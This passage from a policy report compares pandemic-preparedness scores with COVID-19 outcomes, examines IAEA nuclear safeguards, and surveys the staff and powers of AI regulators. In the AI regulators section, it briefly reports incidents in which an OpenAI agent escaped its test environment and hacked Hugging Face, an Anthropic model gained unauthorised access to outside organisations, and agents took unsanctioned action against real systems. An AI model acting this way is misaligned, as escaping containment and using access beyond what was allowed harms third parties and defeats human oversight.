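Lee and colleagues note that in 2016 the United States scored 82 per cent on its external evaluation and Bangladesh 46 per cent. The United States later recorded four times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people as Bangladesh. But Americans are older and have more chronic illness, so a fair comparison has to adjust for such differences.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared COVID-19 outcomes in 177 countries over the 21 months to September 2021. They estimated what each country's infection rate would have been with the world's average income, altitude, population density and seasonal risk. They adjusted the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, for age, body weight, smoking and other health risks. They then tested 28 indicators one at a time against the adjusted figures.

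Neither the external evaluation scores nor the Global Health Security Index, a separate preparedness ranking that researchers outside WHO launched in 2019, explained infections or fatality. Two general measures of state capacity, government effectiveness and state fragility, also had no significant link with either outcome. These results complicate the claim that state capacity is the binding constraint.

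Infections were lower where people trusted their government and especially where they trusted one another. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that, if the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented 12.9 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented 40.3 per cent. They suggest that people with more trust are more willing to keep their distance and accept vaccines, and among middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust did have higher vaccine coverage. But these are correlations between national averages, and distrust is most common in unequal and corrupt countries, so something other than trust may explain the difference in infections. The background factors left about 60 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

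Satria and Tsai (2025), in *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, used a broader outcome, a 2021 "resilience" score for 80 countries. The score ran from 0 to 12, with up to four points each for reopening, epidemic severity and quality of life. After they adjusted for civil liberties and government effectiveness, a self-assessment score 25 points higher was associated with about one more point of resilience. Of the three parts, only quality of life was significantly associated with self-assessment scores when taken separately. It combines happiness, peace, economic growth and human development, which depend far more on a country's general circumstances than on how its government handled the virus.

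### How good counting makes a country look worse

Jain, Lee, and Satria and Tsai all relied on recorded cases or deaths, and these depend on how well a country counts. Take two invented countries with equal populations:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity score | High | Low |
| True deaths | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share recorded | 75% | 10% |
| Recorded deaths | 750 | 400 |

A's recorded death toll is almost twice B's, although B lost four times as many people. The records rank the two countries correctly only if B's true toll is more than 7.5 times A's, because A records 7.5 times as large a share of its deaths as B does. Ranking authorities by reported AI incidents would mislead in the same way, placing the most diligent near the bottom.

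The recording rates in the table are realistic. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) divided each country's reported COVID-19 deaths by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimate of the true number. High-income countries recorded 74.6 per cent of their deaths and 28.2 per cent of their infections in 2020 and 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded 8.8 per cent and 0.45 per cent respectively. Better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of both, even after adjustment for income. A Global Health Security score 10 per cent higher was associated with a recording rate 14.9 per cent higher for infections and 10.6 per cent higher for deaths.

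Ledesma and colleagues then replaced the reported totals with the estimated ones, and higher scores now went with less disease. A score 10 per cent higher was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections in the first 100 days after a country's first case and 9.1 per cent fewer in the first 300. Age-adjusted deaths were 15.7 per cent lower in the first 100 days and 10.3 per cent lower in the first 300, though the last figure is only borderline significant.

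In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) found a similar pattern within the United States. Early in 2020, states rated better prepared reported more COVID-19 deaths. Later that year, higher scores on one of the two preparedness indices were associated with lower excess mortality (deaths above the normal level), which does not depend on who gets tested.

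### Two teams, one set of estimates

Undercounting cannot explain the result for 177 countries, because Bollyky and colleagues also used the institute's corrected estimates. Two teams therefore reached opposite conclusions from much the same data.

Part of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Bollyky and colleagues tested 28 indicators and accepted an association only if its p-value was below 0.0018, which is 0.05 divided by 28. Ledesma and colleagues give a ratio of 0.91 for infections at 300 days, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 0.99. That implies a p-value of about 0.02, which would have failed the stricter test. Their result for the external evaluation, 0.84 with an interval from 0.76 to 0.94, implies a p-value of about 0.001 and would have passed, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for altitude, season and population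 density, while Ledesma and colleagues adjusted infections only for income. Finally, Bollyky and colleagues followed the pandemic through the arrival of vaccines and new variants, while the advantage that Ledesma and colleagues found was largest in the first 100 days.

The estimates are shaky. Where a country has few direct data, the institute predicts its infections and deaths from the country's other characteristics. It estimates that Afghanistan had 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to excess-death estimates from WHO and from *The Economist*, the preparedness index no longer predicted how completely countries had counted their deaths. One member of the team also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation that helped to create the index. It is plausible that capable states count better, and this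 fits most of the evidence. It is less certain that they also had fewer infections and deaths, because that finding depends heavily on one institute's models.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, think critics have judged the scores by the wrong standard. Governments use the scores to find gaps and to hold one another to their duties under the Regulations. The death toll on a given date is also a crude measure of success, since it leaves out schooling, jobs and how a country fared later. In their view, the capacities are necessary but not sufficient for a good response, because a country also needs leaders who use them and a public that cooperates. The scores leave out leadership because countries can't hold each other accountable for having good leaders.

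If this defence is right and a capacity is necessary, countries that lack it should all do badly, while countries that have it may do well or badly, so average results should still improve as scores rise. Bollyky and colleagues found no such trend, and they name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as low scorers with low rates of infection and death. They call a high score unnecessary as well as insufficient. Those cases are evidence against Stoto and colleagues if the estimates are right, but the estimates are least reliable for poor countries with little testing, such as Burundi.

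Stoto and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Ledesma and others, in which countries with higher Global Health Security scores had fewer excess deaths over two years. Of the index's parts, the "risk environment" score, which covers government effectiveness and public confidence in the authorities, had the strongest link. Stoto and colleagues count this in the index's favour, but it supports Bollyky and colleagues almost as well, because the part that predicted best has the least to do with laboratories and epidemiologists, and adding laboratories does little where trust or leadership is lacking.

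### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

A government may have a capacity but be unable to use it when it is needed. *A Public Health Preparedness Logic Model* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Union, uses the word "capabilities" only for the ability to use capacities effectively in an emergency. A government with a signed plan and a trained laboratory team has capacities, but it also needs the capability to get the team's results to a minister in time to close a market.

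Jain and colleagues observe that the external evaluation focuses more on whether policies, procedures and systems exist than on their quality or whether a country could expand them quickly. Suppose a national laboratory can process 1,000 samples a day and normally receives 100. If an epidemic doubles the number every four days, samples exceed capacity after about 13 days (4 × log₂10). Doubling the laboratory's capacity would delay this by only four days. Either laboratory could handle a local outbreak that peaks at 500 samples a day. Even accurate scores could therefore predict how well countries control small outbreaks but not how well they perform in a pandemic. In April 2020 the United States had carried out almost 4 million tests and Nigeria, with nearly two-thirds as many people, almost 7,000.

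Some governments seem to have learned from the pandemic that they had scored themselves too highly. Satria and colleagues compared the self-assessments of 154 countries for 2019 and 2020, expecting scores to fall. Scores rose in 98 countries, including 37 of the 46 lower-middle-income countries but only 18 of the 44 high-income ones. Among the other 56, scores for the focal point, food safety and communicating risks to the public fell significantly. They suggest that rich countries were judging themselves more strictly, while poorer ones had put new money into disease control. They also warn that some governments may have assessed themselves for 2020 before the pandemic had tested them.

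### Exercises and reviews

WHO's monitoring framework has two further voluntary tools meant to expose such weaknesses. In a simulation exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency, either by talking it through or by actually sending the messages, people and samples. In an after-action review, responders to a real event compare their plans with what happened and look for the reasons for any differences.

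An exercise can measure how long each step of a response takes, which a five-level score cannot. The organisers might send a mock alert to the national focal point at three on a Sunday morning and record when the duty officer answers, when the agriculture ministry hands over its data and when a minister approves the notification. A focal point at level 3 already knows that other ministries delay it, but the government would learn from the exercise which ministry caused the delay and how many hours it lasted. An AI authority could run a similar exercise with an invented incident at a hospital.

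*Learning from COVID-19* (Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine studies of self-assessment scores. Higher scores generally went with fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths, but this association faded as the pandemic went on, and some high-scoring countries still had high death rates. The paper recommends greater use of both self-assessments and exercises, but the nine studies concern self-assessment, so they cannot show whether countries that hold more exercises do better.

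Exercises also leave out much of what went wrong in 2020. In a rehearsal, ministers don't have to deal with angry airlines after closing an airport, and the public doesn't have to decide whether to believe the announcement. After-action reviews do cover real decisions made under pressure, but only for events that somebody noticed.

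## Nuclear safeguards and the national systems they depend on

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation within the UN system, uses nuclear safeguards to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are stronger than those on countries' health capacities, which are scored by experts who visit for a week and start from the government's own draft. The IAEA employs inspectors, seals containers, runs cameras inside plants and publishes its conclusions every year. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But the IAEA starts from figures that governments supply, and some supply them late, incompletely or not at all. Its record therefore shows how far an international body can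 make up for weak national authorities.

### From a plant's scales to a yearly conclusion

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. Under that agreement, each government must run a national accounting system to record and control nuclear material. Yamada explains in *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance* that a state's reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depend on this system.

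At a plant that turns plutonium into reactor fuel, operators weigh and sample the material that arrives, leaves and remains in stock, and send the figures to the national authority. The authority should check them before it reports to the IAEA. Its first report gives the complete starting inventory, and later ones update it. IAEA inspectors then visit the plant, measure some of the material themselves and compare the results with the state's report.

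Both sides also work out a balance, called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant opens the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 600, ships 590 and finds 402 in its stores at the end. On paper, 8 kg are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. The plant may have lost nothing, because every measurement contains an error. If the IAEA set its alarm so that an honest plant triggered it one year in twenty, and the errors followed a normal curve, the chance of noticing a real loss of 8 kg would depend on how precisely the plant measures:

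| Standard deviation of the balance | Alarm level | Chance of noticing an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |
| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% |
| 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% |

Inspectors can keep containers sealed between visits and take their own samples, so they do not depend on this sum alone. Poor measurement can also raise false alarms. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted report to its governing board, lists 21 accounting areas where operators' measurements were biased or poor, or their bookkeeping was faulty. The balances in these areas differed from zero by more than chance would explain, although the IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted material. Most plants that handle nuclear material in bulk are in industrial countries, so this weakness is not confined to poor ones.

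The IAEA then puts the state's reports and its own inspection results beside satellite images, trade data and other information, and draws a conclusion. How much it can conclude depends on which agreements the state has signed. Since 1997 states have been able to add a second agreement, the additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. Only with that protocol in force can the IAEA conclude that *all* nuclear material in a country stayed in peaceful use, including any that the government might have hidden. The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024, with these results:

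| Legal position of the state | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation under way | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
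| Comprehensive agreement with the original small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Agreements for particular facilities (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Covered items remained in peaceful use |
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The first figure was again 75 for 2025 and the second was 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Guinea and Somalia also brought their agreements into force in 2026, which seems to leave Equatorial Guinea as the only treaty member without one.

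The IAEA's strongest safeguards conclusion does not go mainly to the states with the strongest administrations. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) gives that conclusion to Burkina Faso, Madagascar, Mali and Tajikistan, and a narrower one to Argentina and Brazil, which have substantial nuclear industries but no additional protocol in force. Mexico has a protocol in force, but the IAEA was still evaluating the country. A poor country with hardly any nuclear material gives the IAEA little to evaluate, and a small office can meet most of the protocol's requirements once the country has accepted it.

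### Where national authorities fall short

The IAEA's report for 2019 found that nuclear laws in about a quarter of states did not cover everything that safeguards require. An official in such a country may have no legal power to demand records from a hospital or university laboratory that holds uranium. Some states had no national safeguards authority at all. A small quantities protocol excuses countries with little nuclear material from most safeguards duties. Of the 94 states that had one at the end of 2019, a quarter, or about 23, had nobody who reliably answered the IAEA's messages.

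In 20 states with at least one nuclear facility, the national authority had only a limited ability to verify what operators told it, which is the weakness that matters most for the reliability of the figures. Such an authority passes on the plant's figures with little added assurance that they are correct. Some authorities also lacked independence from the operators they supervised, a problem that more training would not fix.

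Reports were often late or missing. About 80 per cent of the states with an additional protocol sent the declarations it requires, but 23 sent none for the year, including 16 that had never sent a first declaration. Another 18 states sent theirs significantly late, and ten of them had done so before. In each of the seven years to 2019, more than 30 per cent of states with an additional protocol had such problems.

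Capacity explains these failures only in part. Twenty-one of the 23 states that sent no declarations had a small quantities protocol, so they had little to declare and little reason to assign anyone the task. Other problems look more like reluctance. Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared plants. About one state in five restricted or delayed the approval of individual inspectors, and around one in ten caused difficulties over visas. Visa delays may come from understaffed consulates, but rejecting particular inspectors is a deliberate choice. In the most extreme case, the IAEA (2026) reported that by June 2026 Iran had given inspectors no access for nearly a year to the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025, which a shortage of accountants does not explain.

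Some of the problems have persisted. The statement for 2023 explains the difficulties in almost the same words as the 2019 report: some states have not set up an accounting system, and some authorities lack the necessary legal power, independence, resources or technical skill. The IAEA offers training, advisory missions and a capacity-building programme called COMPASS, but it described progress up to 2019 as modest.

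Despite these shortcomings, the IAEA was able to draw conclusions in 2019. It reported that it had found nothing that raised concern about proliferation, but that the shortcomings had required extra effort and money. For 21 states, it had to do additional work to get answers to its questions. It spent about €163 million on nuclear verification that year, including voluntary contributions.

In nuclear safeguards, unlike in the six-step chain for incident reports, the IAEA can check the facts itself. Suppose a national authority would catch 70 per cent of false entries in a plant's books, and IAEA inspectors, working independently, would also catch 70 per cent. Then 9 per cent would escape both (0.3 × 0.3). If the authority caught nothing, the share escaping would more than triple to 30 per cent, but the inspectors would still catch the rest.

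However, the two checks are not fully independent. Inspectors decide where to go partly from the state's own declarations, so a building missing from the declarations can escape both. The IAEA still considers it very likely that a building destroyed in 2007 at Dair Alzour in Syria was a reactor that the government should have declared. Syria had an agreement with the IAEA, and inspectors visited its small research reactor, but better bookkeeping there would not have revealed the other building.

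### Small quantities protocols

The small quantities protocol dates from 1974, when many countries were joining the treaty with almost no nuclear material. It was open to a state that kept no nuclear material in a nuclear facility and held less than the limits in the IAEA's model agreement:

- one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, added together by a formula
- ten tonnes of natural uranium, including uranium depleted only slightly
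- twenty tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium
- twenty tonnes of thorium.

The formula discounts uranium more the further it is from weapons grade. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, so one kilogram at 90 per cent counts as 0.9 kg. Below 20 per cent, it counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. For ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent, the multiplier is 5 × 0.04² = 0.008, so a state would reach the one-kilogram limit at 125 kg.

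The original protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures in a state's safeguards agreement while the state stayed below the limits. The state did not have to send the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material or early designs of planned facilities. The IAEA could not carry out verification in the country or establish whether it had any nuclear facilities.

The exemption was circular. A state qualified because it had very little material, and the protocol then suspended the report and visits that could have confirmed this. An AI regime that excused countries with few advanced chips from reporting them would have the same flaw.

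In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors called the original small quantities protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new text. Under the new text, a state that has or plans a nuclear facility can no longer use the protocol. States that still qualify must send an initial inventory report, and the IAEA regains the right to inspect them, though some other procedures remain suspended. To switch, a government only has to exchange letters with the IAEA.

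The change has taken two decades. At the end of 2019, 32 states still used the original text, about 40 per cent fewer than a decade earlier. The number fell to 21 by the end of 2023 and 15 a year later. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 86 states used the revised text by 30 June 2025 and 13 used the original. The IAEA had counted 81 states using the revised text a year earlier. Of the 21 states on the 2023 list, those that have not since changed are Barbados, Bhutan, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Kiribati, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Nepal, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen. The European Union noted in June 2026 that more states had amended their protocols during 2025, and that some still had not.

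The IAEA no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for states that still have the original version of the small quantities protocol. For 2023 it reported that declared material had stayed in peaceful use in all of these states, including Myanmar and Yemen, although the protocol had never obliged them to declare their material. The same statement warned that the IAEA would stop drawing this conclusion, and for 2024 it did. The totals changed because the IAEA stopped treating an absence of information as a finding, not because the states became less careful.

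### Legal text or weak administration

Several of the remaining 13 governments are clearly weak. Yemen and Myanmar are at war, and Kiribati has a tiny civil service with more urgent work. But this does not by itself show that such states are unable to update their protocols.

The states that have already changed cast doubt on weak administration as the reason others keep the original text of the small quantities protocol. Ethiopia, Haiti and Sudan were all on that text as recently as 2018, but none was by the end of 2023. Their administrations are hardly stronger than those of Barbados or Trinidad and Tobago, which have not moved. Saudi Arabia had money and trained staff, and it took part in the pilot phase of COMPASS to strengthen its accounting system while its agreement still suspended most of the requirements that system existed to meet. It gave up the protocol only in 2024, the same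 year as Bolivia. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes giving up the protocol altogether as the proper step for states that no longer meet the criteria for reduced safeguards.

Between 2013 and 2019 about two states a year gave up the original text, and in 2023 only one did. In 2024, when the IAEA's warning took effect, six did. Losing the IAEA's favourable yearly safeguards conclusion may have persuaded governments that had not acted on two decades of reminders. But the numbers are small, and ten states had also given up the text between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, before the warning, so other factors must have contributed too.

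A test of the kind used for economic reforms shows more clearly that the legal text limits safeguards in these 13 countries before staffing does. If a donor paid for ten nuclear accountants in one of them and nothing else changed, the IAEA would still have no right to demand a first inventory or send inspectors, and it would still draw no conclusion. If the government instead exchanged letters with the IAEA and hired nobody, the IAEA could ask for the inventory and send inspectors.

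Once the text has changed, the constraint moves, as it did in the example of the incident files, and administration becomes the next limit. A government on the revised text has to identify and record who holds nuclear material in the country, including old sources in universities and shielding in hospital equipment. In 2019, four of the five first inventories due from such states arrived, as did two others that had missed earlier deadlines. Most small governments can therefore do this, although the quarter of protocol states without a responsive contact will struggle.

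### Inspection effort follows the path to a weapon

Safeguards would cost far more if the IAEA inspected every country equally. The model agreement already required the IAEA to concentrate on the stages at which a state could readily make weapons material, and to do as little as possible elsewhere. Over the past decade the IAEA has developed a procedure for applying this principle, and its 2025 report describes it.

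A team of IAEA staff first lists the paths by which a given state could obtain enough material for one weapon. A path might begin with diverting fuel from a declared plant, using a declared plant for a forbidden purpose, building a secret one, or some combination. The team then estimates how long each path would take. To keep these estimates consistent, experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret plant, with standard processing times and a list of the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build it. The IAEA sorts paths into those that would take two years or less, between two and five years, and five years or more.

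Short paths and paths that use more sensitive material get higher detection goals. The team breaks each path into steps, sets a detection target for each step, and chooses the cheapest mix of inspections, samples, satellite images or other measures that would meet the targets. One visit can serve several targets.

Inspectors would treat three hypothetical countries differently. The first has a plant that enriches uranium for power stations and could in principle produce weapons-grade uranium within months, so inspectors would visit often. The second has a research reactor and some chemists, but would have to build a secret plant to separate plutonium, which might take three years. The third has a few tonnes of uranium ore and some radioactive sources in hospitals. It would have to build everything, which would take more than five years, so an occasional visit and a review of its paperwork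 may be enough. Weak authority matters least in the third country, even though its authority may be the weakest of the three.

By the middle of 2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which already had its strongest conclusion. For almost all of them the expected number of yearly visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA is still adapting the method for states it knows less about, including many of the weakest. But at the end of 2023 the states with individual IAEA plans, written by this or an older method, held 97 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards in countries with comprehensive agreements. Weak administration is therefore a serious problem in the 20 or so states that have a nuclear facility and an authority unable to check it, rather than in the larger number that have neither a facility nor much of an authority.

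This division of effort depends on two assumptions. One is that the IAEA has judged a state's technical abilities correctly. It reassesses them regularly, but a government can build a bomb sooner by buying a finished design or hiring foreign engineers. The other is that a country is dangerous mainly through what it could build for itself. In 2003 a shipment bound for Libya's secret enrichment programme contained centrifuge parts that the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had ordered from a factory in Malaysia, which had no enrichment programme. An analysis of how long Malaysia would need to build a bomb would have given no reason to look at the factory.

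### Resolution 1540 and the limits of a legal record

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after the Khan network came to light. It binds every UN member, including those that have not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. States must prohibit private groups from making, acquiring or transporting such weapons. They must also account for and protect sensitive materials, police their borders, and control exports and goods in transit. Export control is only as effective as its weakest enforcer, because a smuggler can choose the port with the laxest customs office.

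The Security Council did not assign an inspectorate to check all this. Instead, a committee of its members, with a small group of experts, keeps a table for each country, known as the matrix. The rows list the resolution's requirements for each type of weapon, and the columns record the country's legal framework and enforcement measures. The experts fill in each matrix from national reports and other official documents, and mark a field when they find a relevant measure. A mark does not certify that the state has fully met the requirement, and the committee does not treat the matrices as a measure of compliance. The committee's latest full review of the resolution ended in 2022, when the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

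The enforcement column also relies on documents, which show the penalties in a statute more readily than how often anybody applies them. Suppose a country passes a law requiring a licence to export certain vacuum pumps useful in enrichment. The experts can mark the field, but stopping an illegal shipment still requires a customs officer who opens the right container and recognises the pump, a licensing office that asks who the buyer is, and a prosecutor willing to take the case. If officers open 2 per cent of containers and recognise a listed pump half the time, a smuggler has a 99 per cent chance of getting through. A country that catches half of all such shipments could have an identical matrix. Malaysia passed a law on strategic exports in 2010, but nobody could tell from the text alone how its customs officers would enforce it.

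According to IAEA figures for 2019, ten states with at least one nuclear facility had laws that were too narrow, while 20 had authorities with little ability to check what operators reported. A survey of statutes would therefore have missed at least ten of those 20.

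## How much staff, authority and data AI regulators have now

The nuclear record shows that readers can learn little from a statute about the people who must apply it. Researchers have published far more about AI regulators' legal powers than about their staff or budgets, so any inventory for late 2026 has gaps. The most complete information is on the European Union's AI Office.

### The EU AI Office

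The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that supply general-purpose models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for late July, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

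The Office has had trouble growing. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, but still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Judging by the 2026 total, it appears to have hired fewer people than planned. The think tank Pour Demain, whose findings appear in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit would have to grow about fourfold to reach that number, if it is the right comparison.

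Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about events that summer, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first test of the rules. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing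 models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

In August the Office gained the power to demand information that companies had until then been free to withhold. The Commission was adding staff at the time, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, but a few weeks' recruitment can't have changed the team much. Legal power was therefore probably a tighter limit than staff on gathering information.

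It is less clear what limits the Office now. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the two companies' answers and might open formal investigations that month. A small team may need time. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, and some argue that its research exemption applies to them. More engineers would help with the review but would not settle the legal dispute.

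### National authorities and testing institutes

In April 2026, Chowdhury and Das reported that eight member states had a national enforcement body. They do not date the count, and more states may have acted since, so the current number is uncertain. Even a complete list of authorities would not show how many inspectors each one employs.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moves oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models to the AI Office in Brussels, according to a document from the Council of the EU. This spares weak national authorities a difficult job but gives more work to the Office, which already struggles to recruit.

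Britain's AI Security Institute has technical skill but no legal power. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems. In July 2026 the institute published an account of nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Britain's laws on online safety and crime include binding rules that affect AI, but none of these rules imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

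The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), much of the federal approach relies on executive policy and federal agencies' existing powers, and many of the binding rules come from states. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

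### Plans without offices

In poorer countries, the regulator often exists only in a policy document or a bill. The entries for Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia and Rwanda come from Chowdhury and Das, and the others from Schwab and colleagues:

| Country | Planned | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers | Policy released in early 2026; one new authority will probably start with about a dozen officials |
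| Ghana | Responsible AI Office | Did not exist in April 2026 |
| Indonesia | AI Ethics Council, from a 2020 strategy | Did not exist in April 2026 |
| Kenya | AI Commissioner's office; a regulator to accredit AI auditors | Bill in committee in July 2026 |
| Nigeria | A regulator to accredit AI auditors; yearly ministerial report on compliance | Bill in committee in July 2026 |
| Rwanda | Responsible AI Office | Had not opened in April 2026 |
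| South Africa | National AI policy | Government withdrew the draft in April 2026 |

Rwanda's AI policy would cost US$15.3 million a year if spending were spread evenly over five years. Rwanda had raised US$1.2 million by 2023, enough for about four weeks. The policy also covers health care, farming and rural services, so a regulator would receive only part of the money.

Chowdhury and Das argue that such countries copy the structure of European regulation without the institutions and experience it depends on. The EU took three years to write its AI Act and already had data protection law, market surveillance authorities and decades of regulatory experience. Bangladesh has an income of roughly US$2,800 per person, and its main government databases cannot exchange data. They think an unenforceable framework also does harm, because it misleads citizens into thinking they are protected and investors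 into thinking a working regulator exists. They would start by regulating two or three sectors instead of the whole economy, with compatible government data, training for civil servants, and one well-funded regulator with real authority.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) compares developing countries and reaches a similar view. It explains the rules a government adopts mainly by its capability, with ideology operating within the limits that capability sets. It notes that many small island states depend heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional organisations.

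The title of Chowdhury and Das's article, *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, goes further than their evidence. Their main examples are strategies and policies, which bind no company. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would create binding duties, but neither had passed by the end of July. Since most of these countries have no AI law to enforce yet, Chowdhury and Das are predicting that enforcement will fail. Their prediction is plausible, but for now the lack of a law is a more immediate obstacle than the lack of staff.

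Funding can also make a regulator dependent on its donor. Google committed US$2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, almost twice what Rwanda had raised by 2023 for its whole AI policy. A Google report guided the strategy and recommended putting government computing in the cloud, a service Google sells. A regulator that relies on such funding may be reluctant to act against the donor even if it has enough staff.

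### Nine dedicated regulators in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to find many of the passages and checked each one against the original text. They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines and strategies containing 382 provisions, and recorded where a completed search had found nothing. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

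Only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

The documents name 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. About four in five existed before they took on that role. Schwab and colleagues class nine as dedicated AI regulators, which is generous because five of them, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian safety institutes, have no enforcement powers. Governments set up or planned 31 of the 144 bodies specifically for AI. Four of these have enforcement powers on paper: the EU AI Office, two Emirati bodies, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that does not exist yet.

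A ban works only if somebody notices when a company breaks it, but 56 per cent of the 127 prohibitions in the sample give no indication of who that would be. Of the rest, over half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only about eight name somebody else, such as the police in Taiwan, a ministry buying AI in Japan or an election official in Singapore. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar evaluation body, but no prohibition names one as its monitor. Even the EU AI Office, which can now enforce rules on prohibited practices, has no explicit duty to look for breaches.

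Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers that each body has on paper, not whether it has the staff, budget or skill to use them. Legal texts can also make a government look weaker than it is. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as mandatory, although Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issues its AI guidance as advice, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

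### The case for existing regulators

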